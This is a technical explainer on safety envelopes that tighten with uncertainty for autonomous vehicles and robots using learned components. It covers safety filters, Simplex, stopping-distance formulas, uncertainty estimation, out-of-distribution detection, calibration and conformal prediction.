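# Safety Envelopes That Adapt to Uncertainty in Autonomous Systems with Learned Components

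## What a safety envelope is and why it should depend on uncertainty

A safety envelope is the set of states an automated system may be in and actions it may take at a given moment. A car's envelope might set a top speed and a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead, while a robot arm's might restrict it to a region of the workspace and cap its force. Engineers have long put such limits on machines whose behaviour they could describe with equations. They now also put them on learned components, such as perception networks and control policies, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

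A learned component can work very well on inputs that resemble its training data and fail without warning on others. Researchers have therefore developed safety envelopes that change during operation. The system computes an uncertainty signal, a number that estimates how reliable the learned component is at that moment. The envelope shrinks when the signal worsens, so that a car slows down or a robot arm keeps further away from people, and widens again when the signal improves.

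### How a filter works

A module called a safety filter enforces the envelope. Many times a second, the main controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The filter uses the current state to check whether the action would keep the system inside the envelope. If so, the filter passes the action to the motors unchanged. If not, it sends the nearest permitted action instead or switches to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or manoeuvre held in reserve.

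*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks the controller's proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. Some filters do not intervene until the system reaches the boundary, then switch to the fallback. This can make the machine jerk back and forth if the controller keeps pushing towards the limit. Others solve a small optimisation problem at every cycle to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

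The fallback depends on the machine. For a car, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a safe stop on the shoulder, one form of what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020), a simulated six-rotor drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute, which protects people on the ground but ends the flight.

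This approach works even if nobody understands the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system on board detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

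### Where the idea comes from

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the range of speeds and loads within which an aircraft can fly. In modern airliners, a computer between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces blocks or reduces commands that would take the aircraft past its structural or aerodynamic limits.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, and colleagues turned a similar arrangement into a general software design, the Simplex architecture, because factories were afraid to upgrade their software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had brought the line down. Running the program on three computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers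 upgrade one copy, the two old ones outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new copies outvote the old one even when they share a bug. Simplex lets a new controller run the plant as long as the plant stays within stated limits, and a trusted safety controller is ready to take over if it does not. The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and report that control could improve but not degrade.

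Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting routine that is proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast routine may rearrange the list but not alter its items. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order, and the slow routine takes over if the check fails or time runs out, so the final result is always correct. Control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, rejecting any command that might lead to instability and giving the rest "the benefit of doubt". Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose complex main control software should keep the aircraft within the region that a simpler secondary controller, descended from the 747's, can stabilise. Crenshaw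 (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

The limits in these designs are fixed. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposed limits that change, for reasons of oversight more than physics. Machine-learning systems act too fast for a person to approve every decision, yet they fail in ways that call for human judgement. If engineers fully know a system's dynamics, they can prove an envelope safe. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rules for the distances between cars. If they don't know the dynamics fully, they can install something like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which caps price movements without a model of the market.

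Manheim's dynamic envelope lies between the two. Automated monitors detect changes in circumstances, and the limits change under human oversight, at a pace that people can follow. Manheim's example is software that bans propaganda accounts and stops for review when the bots' behaviour shifts. A regulator or an industry body could set the limits. Manheim knew of no existing system of this class and called the idea "essentially a stop-gap measure". Current schemes in robots and cars also use changing limits, but most compute them in real time, without a person approving each change.

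### Allowed states and safe states

A system that obeys a limit now may be unable to obey it a second later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has not yet broken any rule, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A useful envelope has to exclude such states.

Control theorists call what remains an invariant set, meaning a set of states that some available control can keep the system inside for all future time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats invariance as the field's central notion of safety because it gives a guarantee by induction. If the car starts inside the set and the filter allows only actions that end inside it, a safe action will exist at the next step and at every step after that.

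The set depends on the brakes, the road and the fallback as much as on the rule the designer wants to uphold. It also depends on the model engineers used to compute it. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from the model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

### The trouble with a fixed envelope

So the designer has to choose numbers for the model, and with a single fixed envelope there may be no good choice. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the car in front brakes at no more than 1 g and the car behind can brake at 0.6 g or more, the gap has to be 40.5 metres. If the car behind is on ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g, the gap has to be 695 metres, about 28 seconds of driving.

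A fixed gap of 695 metres would make a car useless on an ordinary motorway, but a fixed gap of 40 metres would not guarantee safety on ice. Always assuming the worst would also be impractical in town. Koopman and colleagues remark that treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to run out would cause constant gridlock.

Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers design an automated system, into many small regions. Each region has its own proven envelope, and the car switches between them as conditions change. They admit that this can look like just moving the uncertainty. The proof holds within each region, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. This helps because engineers can test and improve that selection separately. But if the car selects "dry road" on black ice, the proof does not apply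 to the road it is on.

Learned perception makes the choice starker. According to *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), existing filters take a "zero-confidence" view of learned components and keep the system within reach of a backup that never uses their outputs. This is reasonable when the learned component only chooses actions and other sensors report where the machine is. When the machine depends on a network for perception, the filter has to plan without that perception, which the paper considers much too conservative. Relying on the network at all times is no better, since, as *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) notes, the effectiveness of learning-based safety methods is often tied closely to their training conditions.

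The remaining option is to rely on the learned component only as far as current evidence supports, and early experiments favour it. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compared a filter with a fixed switching threshold against one that adjusts its threshold to its recent errors. In two simulated settings, the adjusting filter had fewer safety violations, especially in conditions unlike those of training. However, its guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run but does not rule out a crash on any particular occasion. *When World Models Lie* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. Its method was safer than existing ones in simulation and on hardware, but it has no formal guarantee.

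### What "uncertainty" means

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensor, and more data would not remove it. If a range sensor's readings scatter by ten centimetres, they will still scatter after a million measurements. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A network trained on only a few pictures of overturned lorries is unreliable on them, and a few thousand more might fix that.

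For an envelope the difference is practical. A designer who has measured steady sensor noise can cover it with a constant margin. Epistemic uncertainty varies with how familiar the present scene is, so any constant margin will be too large on a familiar road and too small on a strange one. (Noise varies too, in heavy rain for instance, and the line between the two kinds is less clean in practice than on paper.)

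An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which the component was trained, such as snow for a camera network trained on Californian summers. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for such inputs, but whether the computed uncertainty signal rises depends on the method.

A system is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. If a calibrated perception system reports many detections at 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten should be right. A system that is too cautious in daylight and too confident at night can still be calibrated on average, because the two biases cancel out.

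*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists further sources of uncertainty in learning-based systems, including the choice of training data, whether a human can take over in time, and the safety envelope itself.

### A car that must stop within what it can see

Suppose a car's sensors reliably detect stationary obstacles in its lane out to a distance d. An obstacle beyond d might go undetected. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) states the resulting condition that the longest stopping distance must not exceed the distance at which detection is guaranteed.

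Let v be the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, and τ (tau) the delay between the moment the obstacle comes into range and the moment the brakes act. The car covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. At the highest safe speed the two add up to exactly d:

vτ + v²/(2a) = d

Multiplying by 2a gives the quadratic equation v² + 2aτv − 2ad = 0, and its positive solution is

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

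With a = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the formula gives a speed of −2 + √(4 + 640), or 23.4 m/s (84 km/h), for a reliable range of 80 metres. For 40 metres, it gives −2 + √(4 + 320), or 16 m/s (58 km/h). Halving the range reduces the speed by just under a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

These values are plausible. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) assumes a slower response of 1 s and harder emergency braking of 6.5 m/s², for which the formula permits 26.4 and 17.2 m/s. With no delay, the formula reduces to √(2ad), which *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses to clip the commands of a network that drives directly from sensor input. The road surface matters as much as the sensors. If braking falls from 4 to 2 m/s² while the range stays at 80 metres, the permitted speed drops to 16.9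 m/s. The formula leaves out oncoming traffic, pedestrians who step in from the side, and much else.

A fixed envelope uses one value of d in all weather. If the designer chooses 40 metres to allow for fog, the car drives slower than it needs to on clear days, but a value of 80 metres would void the guarantee in fog. An adaptive envelope puts the current estimate of d into the formula. Regulators have considered rules of this kind. The record of a United Nations session on automated vehicles, published by GlobalAutoRegs (2021), mentions work on provisions for adapting speed when braking performance or detection range is impaired, though the session took no decision.

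### Four links and two ways of being wrong

An adaptive speed limit depends on four steps. First, the car must compute a signal that tracks how far it can see reliably, for example from the disagreement among several networks. Calibration must then turn that signal into a distance with a known error rate. A rule, here the stopping formula, converts the distance into a speed limit, and the filter and the fallback enforce it.

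Enforcement is harder when the limit can change suddenly. Suppose fog cuts d from 80 to 40 metres while the car is travelling at 23.4 m/s. With the same delay and the same brakes, the car needs 2.3 seconds and 48 metres to slow to 16 m/s. It is outside its new envelope for all of that time, even though it was within the old one when the fog arrived.

The signal can be wrong in two directions. A missed danger occurs when it indicates 80 metres but the true value is 40. The car drives at 23.4 m/s, detects a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, covers nearly 12 of those metres before the brakes act, and hits the obstacle at 17.9 m/s (64 km/h). In a false alarm, the signal indicates 40 metres when the true value is 80. The car then slows to 16 m/s unnecessarily, and ten kilometres take 10.4 minutes instead of 7.1. A false alarm can also have more serious effects, such as triggering hard braking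 in front of other traffic or deploying a parachute.

Lazarus and colleagues trained the switch for their drone with a penalty of 1 point for leaving the envelope and a penalty of α, which the designer chooses, for opening the parachute. A high α makes needless parachute landings rarer, but it also makes the switch more likely to keep the main controller in charge when the drone is about to leave its envelope.

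## How a system estimates its own uncertainty while running

A car driving into fog has to estimate how far its sensors can reliably see, using quantities it can compute on board, usually within a fraction of a second. The most obvious candidate is the confidence score that a classification network already outputs for each class, but it is a poor guide. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the function behind these scores only rescales the network's outputs so that they add up to one, and that the results are often overconfident. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such scores on 14 image networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A threshold that let through 95 per cent of familiar images also let through more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

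Researchers have therefore developed other signals. These fall into five families, which differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a quantity at a new point from measurements at nearby points and gives a variance for each prediction. Engineers use it mostly to learn corrections to a physical model from a few numerical inputs. For example, it can learn how much a car's real braking differs from the textbook formula at a given speed and load.

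The designer first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how closely the values at two points should resemble each other. Given n past measurements with noise variance s², the variance at a new point x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any data arrive, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of past points, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past point, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is how much the data reduce the uncertainty.

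With the most common kernel and a single noise-free measurement at distance r, the formula for the variance simplifies to k(x, x)(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)), where ℓ is the distance over which the designer expects the quantity to vary. Suppose a car has measured its braking at 20 m/s and ℓ is 5 m/s. At 22.5 m/s, the standard deviation is 47 per cent of its value before the measurement. At 30 m/s it is 99 per cent, so the measurement reduces the uncertainty there by almost nothing. With ℓ set to 10 m/s, the figures would be 25 and 80 per cent. Setting ℓ too large can therefore make the estimated uncertainty far too small.

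The variance formula uses the points at which the car took measurements, but not the measured values. Those values influence the variance only indirectly, because engineers usually fit ℓ to them. If the brakes wear out, the variance stays low at every speed the car has driven before, although the predictions are now wrong. The standard method also slows down as data accumulate. Preparing the model takes on the order of n³ operations and computing each new variance takes on the order of n², so ten times the data means a hundred times the work per query. The method also works poorly on camera images, because two pictures of the same road can differ in nearly every pixel.

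### Disagreement among several networks

For images and other large inputs, engineers more often use an ensemble. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and run all of them on each input. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer but may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that takes less computation. It runs one network several times on each input, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

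The overall spread of the networks' outputs combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, each network might output a probability distribution for the distance to a parked lorry. The average of these distributions can be broad because each network's estimate is noisy, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or because the networks' estimates differ, which is epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions.

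The Jensen-Rényi divergence isolates a remainder of this kind. For K networks with output distributions p₁ to p_K, it is

D = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

where H is the Rényi entropy, H(p) = log(∫ p(z)^α dz) / (1 − α), and α is a constant that the designer chooses. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use it in a safety filter for robots. They reject the more familiar Kullback-Leibler divergence because it compares only two distributions at a time and depends on their order. With α = 2 and Gaussian outputs the integral has an exact solution, so the robot can compute D directly instead of drawing random samples.

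For two networks whose estimates have the same standard deviation σ and differ by Δ, the formula becomes D = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)). If both networks estimate the lorry's distance as 60 metres, D is zero whether σ is 1 metre or 20, so noise alone does not raise D. If one estimate is 50 metres and the other 70, with σ at 5 metres, D is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. With σ at 20 metres, the same gap gives only 0.12 because it is no larger than σ.

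An ensemble of K networks needs K times the computation and memory of one network. Designers can reduce this by using an ensemble for only a small part of the system. Seo and colleagues freeze the large model that processes the images and train five or ten small predictors on top of it.

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share, and members with the same data and design will share some. Collecting more data does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and represented its epistemic uncertainty with a distribution of possible layers instead of a handful of networks. As the training set grew, the possible layers converged and the uncertainty estimate became worse at picking out unfamiliar images. The estimate measured only uncertainty about which of the three labels to give, and with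 enough data the possible layers will agree on a label even for an image that fits none of them, such as a picture of a boat.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure directly how unusual an input is. Since raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, engineers use features, the numbers in one of the network's last layers before its output. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features e(x), it is

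min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary. Dividing by Σ means that a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar images vary a lot anyway. The network has already computed the features, so the extra cost is a few matrix multiplications.

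But training does not encourage a network to learn features that its task does not need. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The training task had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, selecting the features that proved most useful in hindsight improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection of other sets worse, and a designer does not know in advance what the car will encounter.

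An autoencoder can score an image without using the monitored network's features. It compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. If it was trained only on ordinary driving scenes, it should rebuild a strange one badly, so the score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Ferreira and colleagues see this independence as a weakness because the autoencoder and the monitored network may generalise differently. The autoencoder can then fail on an image that the network handles well, or perfectly rebuild an image that the network gets wrong.

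A raw score still needs a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, use inductive conformal anomaly detection. They set aside some ordinary images for calibration and compute, for each new frame, a p-value: the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. Familiar frames give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and strange frames give values near 0. An alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would be useless, since a camera taking 20 frames a second would cause about one false alarm per second. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the last N p-values:

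M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

Each factor grows as its p-value shrinks, and integrating over ε means the designer does not have to choose a value for it. With N = 10, M is about 0.2 if all ten p-values are 0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, M rises only to 0.4, but if all ten do, it rises to about 180 million. A lasting change therefore sets off the alarm, while one odd frame has little effect. Neighbouring video frames are nearly alike, so the p-values are not independent and M does not provide an exact false-alarm rate.

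One detector uses this window with a network trained to map ordinary images close to a single point, and each image's score is its distance from that point. The detector based on the autoencoder instead rebuilds each frame several times and adds up the evidence over time. In a simulated test, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. The network that estimated the distance to the stationary car had been trained in little or no rain and had an average test error of 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 9 metres and the moving car hit the stationary one.

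Cai and Koutsoukos report very few false alarms across 200 runs and a detection delay of under a second, in which the vehicle travels up to 27 metres. The detector's running time was comparable to that of the network it monitored. They had tuned the thresholds to keep false alarms below two and the average delay below 25 frames, so the results might well be worse in a new kind of weather. In one dry-weather run, the autoencoder's score also jumped because it could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign. Weighting each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate reduced this effect.

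### Checking the sensor and the conditions

Some of the most useful checks involve no neural network. Engineers can look for dead pixels, unusual noise or water droplets on a camera, or measure the picture's brightness and sharpness. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It computes each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these falls among the most extreme values seen in training, for instance the outermost 1 per cent. Another of their monitors uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is inside the approach path the system was designed for, which is part of the system's operational design domain (ODD).

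These checks need very little computation and follow simple rules that engineers can test separately. A check usually outputs a pass or a fail, but it could also estimate visibility for the stopping formula.

The four checks don't measure the content of the scene. An image of an overturned lorry on a clear day can pass because it has normal brightness and plenty of edges. Some poor-quality images also pass. When Dario and colleagues applied a medium frosted-glass blur to their test images, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of them, and the checks rejected only about one in six of those errors.

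### Residuals

Unlike the indirect signals described so far, a residual measures an actual error, the difference r between what a model predicted and what the sensors then observed. Engineers usually scale it by the expected size of the errors to get q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is the covariance matrix that the model predicts for r. For two measured quantities with Gaussian errors, q should exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time, so a run of larger values means that something in the model or the sensors is wrong. This check takes almost no extra computation, because the controller normally makes the prediction anyway. Residuals reveal the worn brakes that a Gaussian process's variance misses, as soon as the car brakes less strongly than predicted.

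Residuals can also fail to reveal a steady error. Suppose a perception network places an obstacle 70 metres away when the true distance is 60. After the car drives 20 metres towards it, the system expects the next estimate to be 50 metres. If the network outputs 50 metres, the residual is zero, even though the true distance is 40.

The more basic limitation of a residual is that it can be computed only after the error has happened, and it contains no information about places the machine has not yet been. Gaussian processes and ensembles can take a proposed action as part of their input, so a filter can compare several actions before choosing one. Feature distances, autoencoders and visibility checks produce a result before the next action, but they evaluate an image that has already arrived, so they cannot rank the actions the machine might take next.

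Many designs combine early and late signals. For example, the filter that Huriot and colleagues tested adjusts its threshold according to its recent errors. Ferreira and colleagues also describe monitors that learn from earlier failures. One uses recordings of previous handovers to predict when a self-driving car is about to hand control back. This gives advance warning, though presumably only of failures that resemble the recorded ones.

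### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these methods test whether an input is unusual, but a safety envelope depends on whether the output is wrong. For example, a network may misclassify a road sign under ordinary conditions even if it correctly classifies one in a snowstorm unlike any in its training data.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside that scope, rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. OOD is also hard to define. When they brightened a standard set of test images in steps, an image network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD.

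They then tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They could simulate one because they had built the test sets and knew which images were OOD. They ran the simulation on 27 OOD datasets and two networks. OOD detection should work best in the tests with unfamiliar classes, because the network cannot be right about them, but the median share of errors caught there was below 93 per cent. The detector missed the remaining errors because they were on familiar images. Results were worse for altered images and for images that an attacker had manipulated, and in those tests the perfect detector also rejected many correct outputs.

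More recent surveys have accepted this to different degrees. Ferreira and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Guérin's, want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. They also warn that published results conflict too much for firm conclusions about which method works best. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) keeps OOD as an umbrella term but separates three cases, using the example of a network that reads European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it but hardly appears in the training data. A third sign may be in the training data and still cause errors, because the training settings kept the network from learning it. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data would have no basis for flagging that third sign.

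The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. They tested the two monitors described above and a third, which records the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and rejects anything outside that range. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the whole test set, and the last column is calculated from the others.

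| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Network's last layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. The two monitors that check only for unusual conditions did only slightly better. The one that checks the network itself did much better, though it still missed four errors in five.

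The order reversed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. In severe fog, the image-property monitor caught nearly all the errors, 28.1 out of 29.3 per cent, while the last-layer monitor caught only 8.0. But the image-property monitor did so by rejecting almost every image, including about 94 per cent of those the network got right. Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions, but conclude that the monitors currently reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

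### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Ensemble disagreement looks like a better candidate, because it concerns the prediction and not just the input. Some robots use it to judge a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions several steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement stays informative over that many steps.

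One study examined the widely used recurrent state space model, which compresses camera images into a compact latent state and predicts how that state will change with each action. The model can feed each prediction back in as the next input to produce a long imagined future, called a rollout, without new images. The tests covered four simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task. Five small networks predicted the next latent state, and a measure closely related to the Jensen-Rényi divergence quantified their disagreement.

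From each training run, Berger and colleagues took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, for a total of 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar rollouts per task. To measure the true error, they added a decoder that translates latent states into body positions, replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

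From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, even though the error kept accumulating. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and flat while the error grew. Berger and colleagues show this as curves over the 50 steps but give no figure for the size of the gap. The pattern held for both versions of the model they tested.

They explain this as the model's predictions drifting towards situations that were common in training. In a car, such a model might start from an icy bend and, within a few imagined steps, predict an ordinary dry road. All five networks would agree on the dry road even though the car was still on ice. When an ensemble instead predicted a simulated runner's joint positions and speeds directly, without using images, its rollouts from unfamiliar starts became unstable and its disagreement rose with the error.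 The drift can also make predictions too optimistic. Over 1,000 random starts per training run, the image-based model systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the gap. It rests on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call it qualitative. Starting states picked for unusually high disagreement would probably show some decline in disagreement afterwards by chance alone, but this cannot explain the results from familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed flat while the error grew. Because the experiment uses high disagreement to identify unfamiliar states, it also cannot measure how often the five networks agree on a wrong prediction at the first step.

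Giving the model a new image at every step largely fixed the problem. Predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and errors from unfamiliar starts shrank. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix it, but they have not tested a remedy. Until someone does, it is reasonable for a filter to use disagreement about the next step, but low disagreement 50 steps ahead offers little reassurance.

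## How well the uncertainty signals are calibrated

Ensemble disagreement, feature distance and residuals are raw numbers that engineers have to calibrate before a car can use them in the stopping formula. The test for good calibration depends on whether the system outputs a probability or a range of values.

### Calibrated probabilities

Suppose a robot reports a confidence C that it will complete a task, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard definition of perfect calibration:

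P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

This extends the earlier nine-in-ten example to every level of confidence. No finite test can check every value of c, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

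A low ECE does not make a signal useful. If a network is right on 80 per cent of images and reports 80 per cent confidence on every image, its ECE is zero, but an envelope based on that signal would never adapt. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which improves when a signal separates successes from failures.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures calibration mainly by rank correlation, which tests whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. A signal can rank every task correctly and still be far too confident about all of them. A correct ranking is enough to decide which task to hand to a person, but not to set a speed limit.

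### Confidence under changed conditions

Engineers usually correct a network's confidence with a small adjustment fitted to held-out data. The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the network's confidence more or less extreme without changing which class it predicts.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well such corrections work on distorted images. They trained image networks on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 80 ways, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE across these distortions and, after the slash, the value that the worst quarter reached or exceeded.

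| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted images, but in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions its confidence was off by 18 percentage points or more. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, it did slightly worse than no correction. Ensembles were the best calibrated on distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Still, every method's calibration got worse with stronger distortion, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on distorted data.

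These were small networks by current standards. Zollo and Zemel studied newer vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. They used the average probability a model assigned to its chosen action as its confidence that it would complete the task. They ran 500 simulated trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set.

In the models that Zollo and Zemel followed through a task, the calibration of this signal improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. They attribute the late decline to the difference between confidence in the next movement and confidence in the outcome. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle can still be quite sure how to move its arm next. Calibration error also varied by up to a factor of two between the parts of a command, such as wrist rotation and gripper position. The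 models had been fine-tuned for these tasks, so the trials mostly show how calibration varies under familiar conditions.

### Split conformal prediction

Setting a speed limit requires a lower bound that the true distance will rarely fall below. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming anything about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

In the split version, engineers set aside n calibration recordings that they did not use for training. Suppose that in each recording they know both the car's estimate of its reliable detection range and the true range. They compute a score s, the estimate minus the true range, so a large score means the car overestimated how far it could see. They then sort the n scores and choose q, the k-th smallest, where

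k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the miss rate the designer will accept. A miss means the true value falls outside the stated range.

A new estimate also has a score, but the car cannot compute it without the true range. If the new score comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the k lowest is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the new score is at most q and the true range is at least the estimate minus q.

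With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 12 metres and the car estimates a range of 80 metres, it should plan for 68. With the braking figures used earlier, the stopping formula then gives a maximum speed of 21.4 m/s instead of 23.4.

The claim that the new score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the n + 1 scores doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If the new recording comes from fog and the old ones from clear days, its score is likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee fails.

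The method also needs enough data, because q is finite only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). A miss rate of one in a thousand therefore requires at least 999 recordings, and one in a million requires nearly a million.

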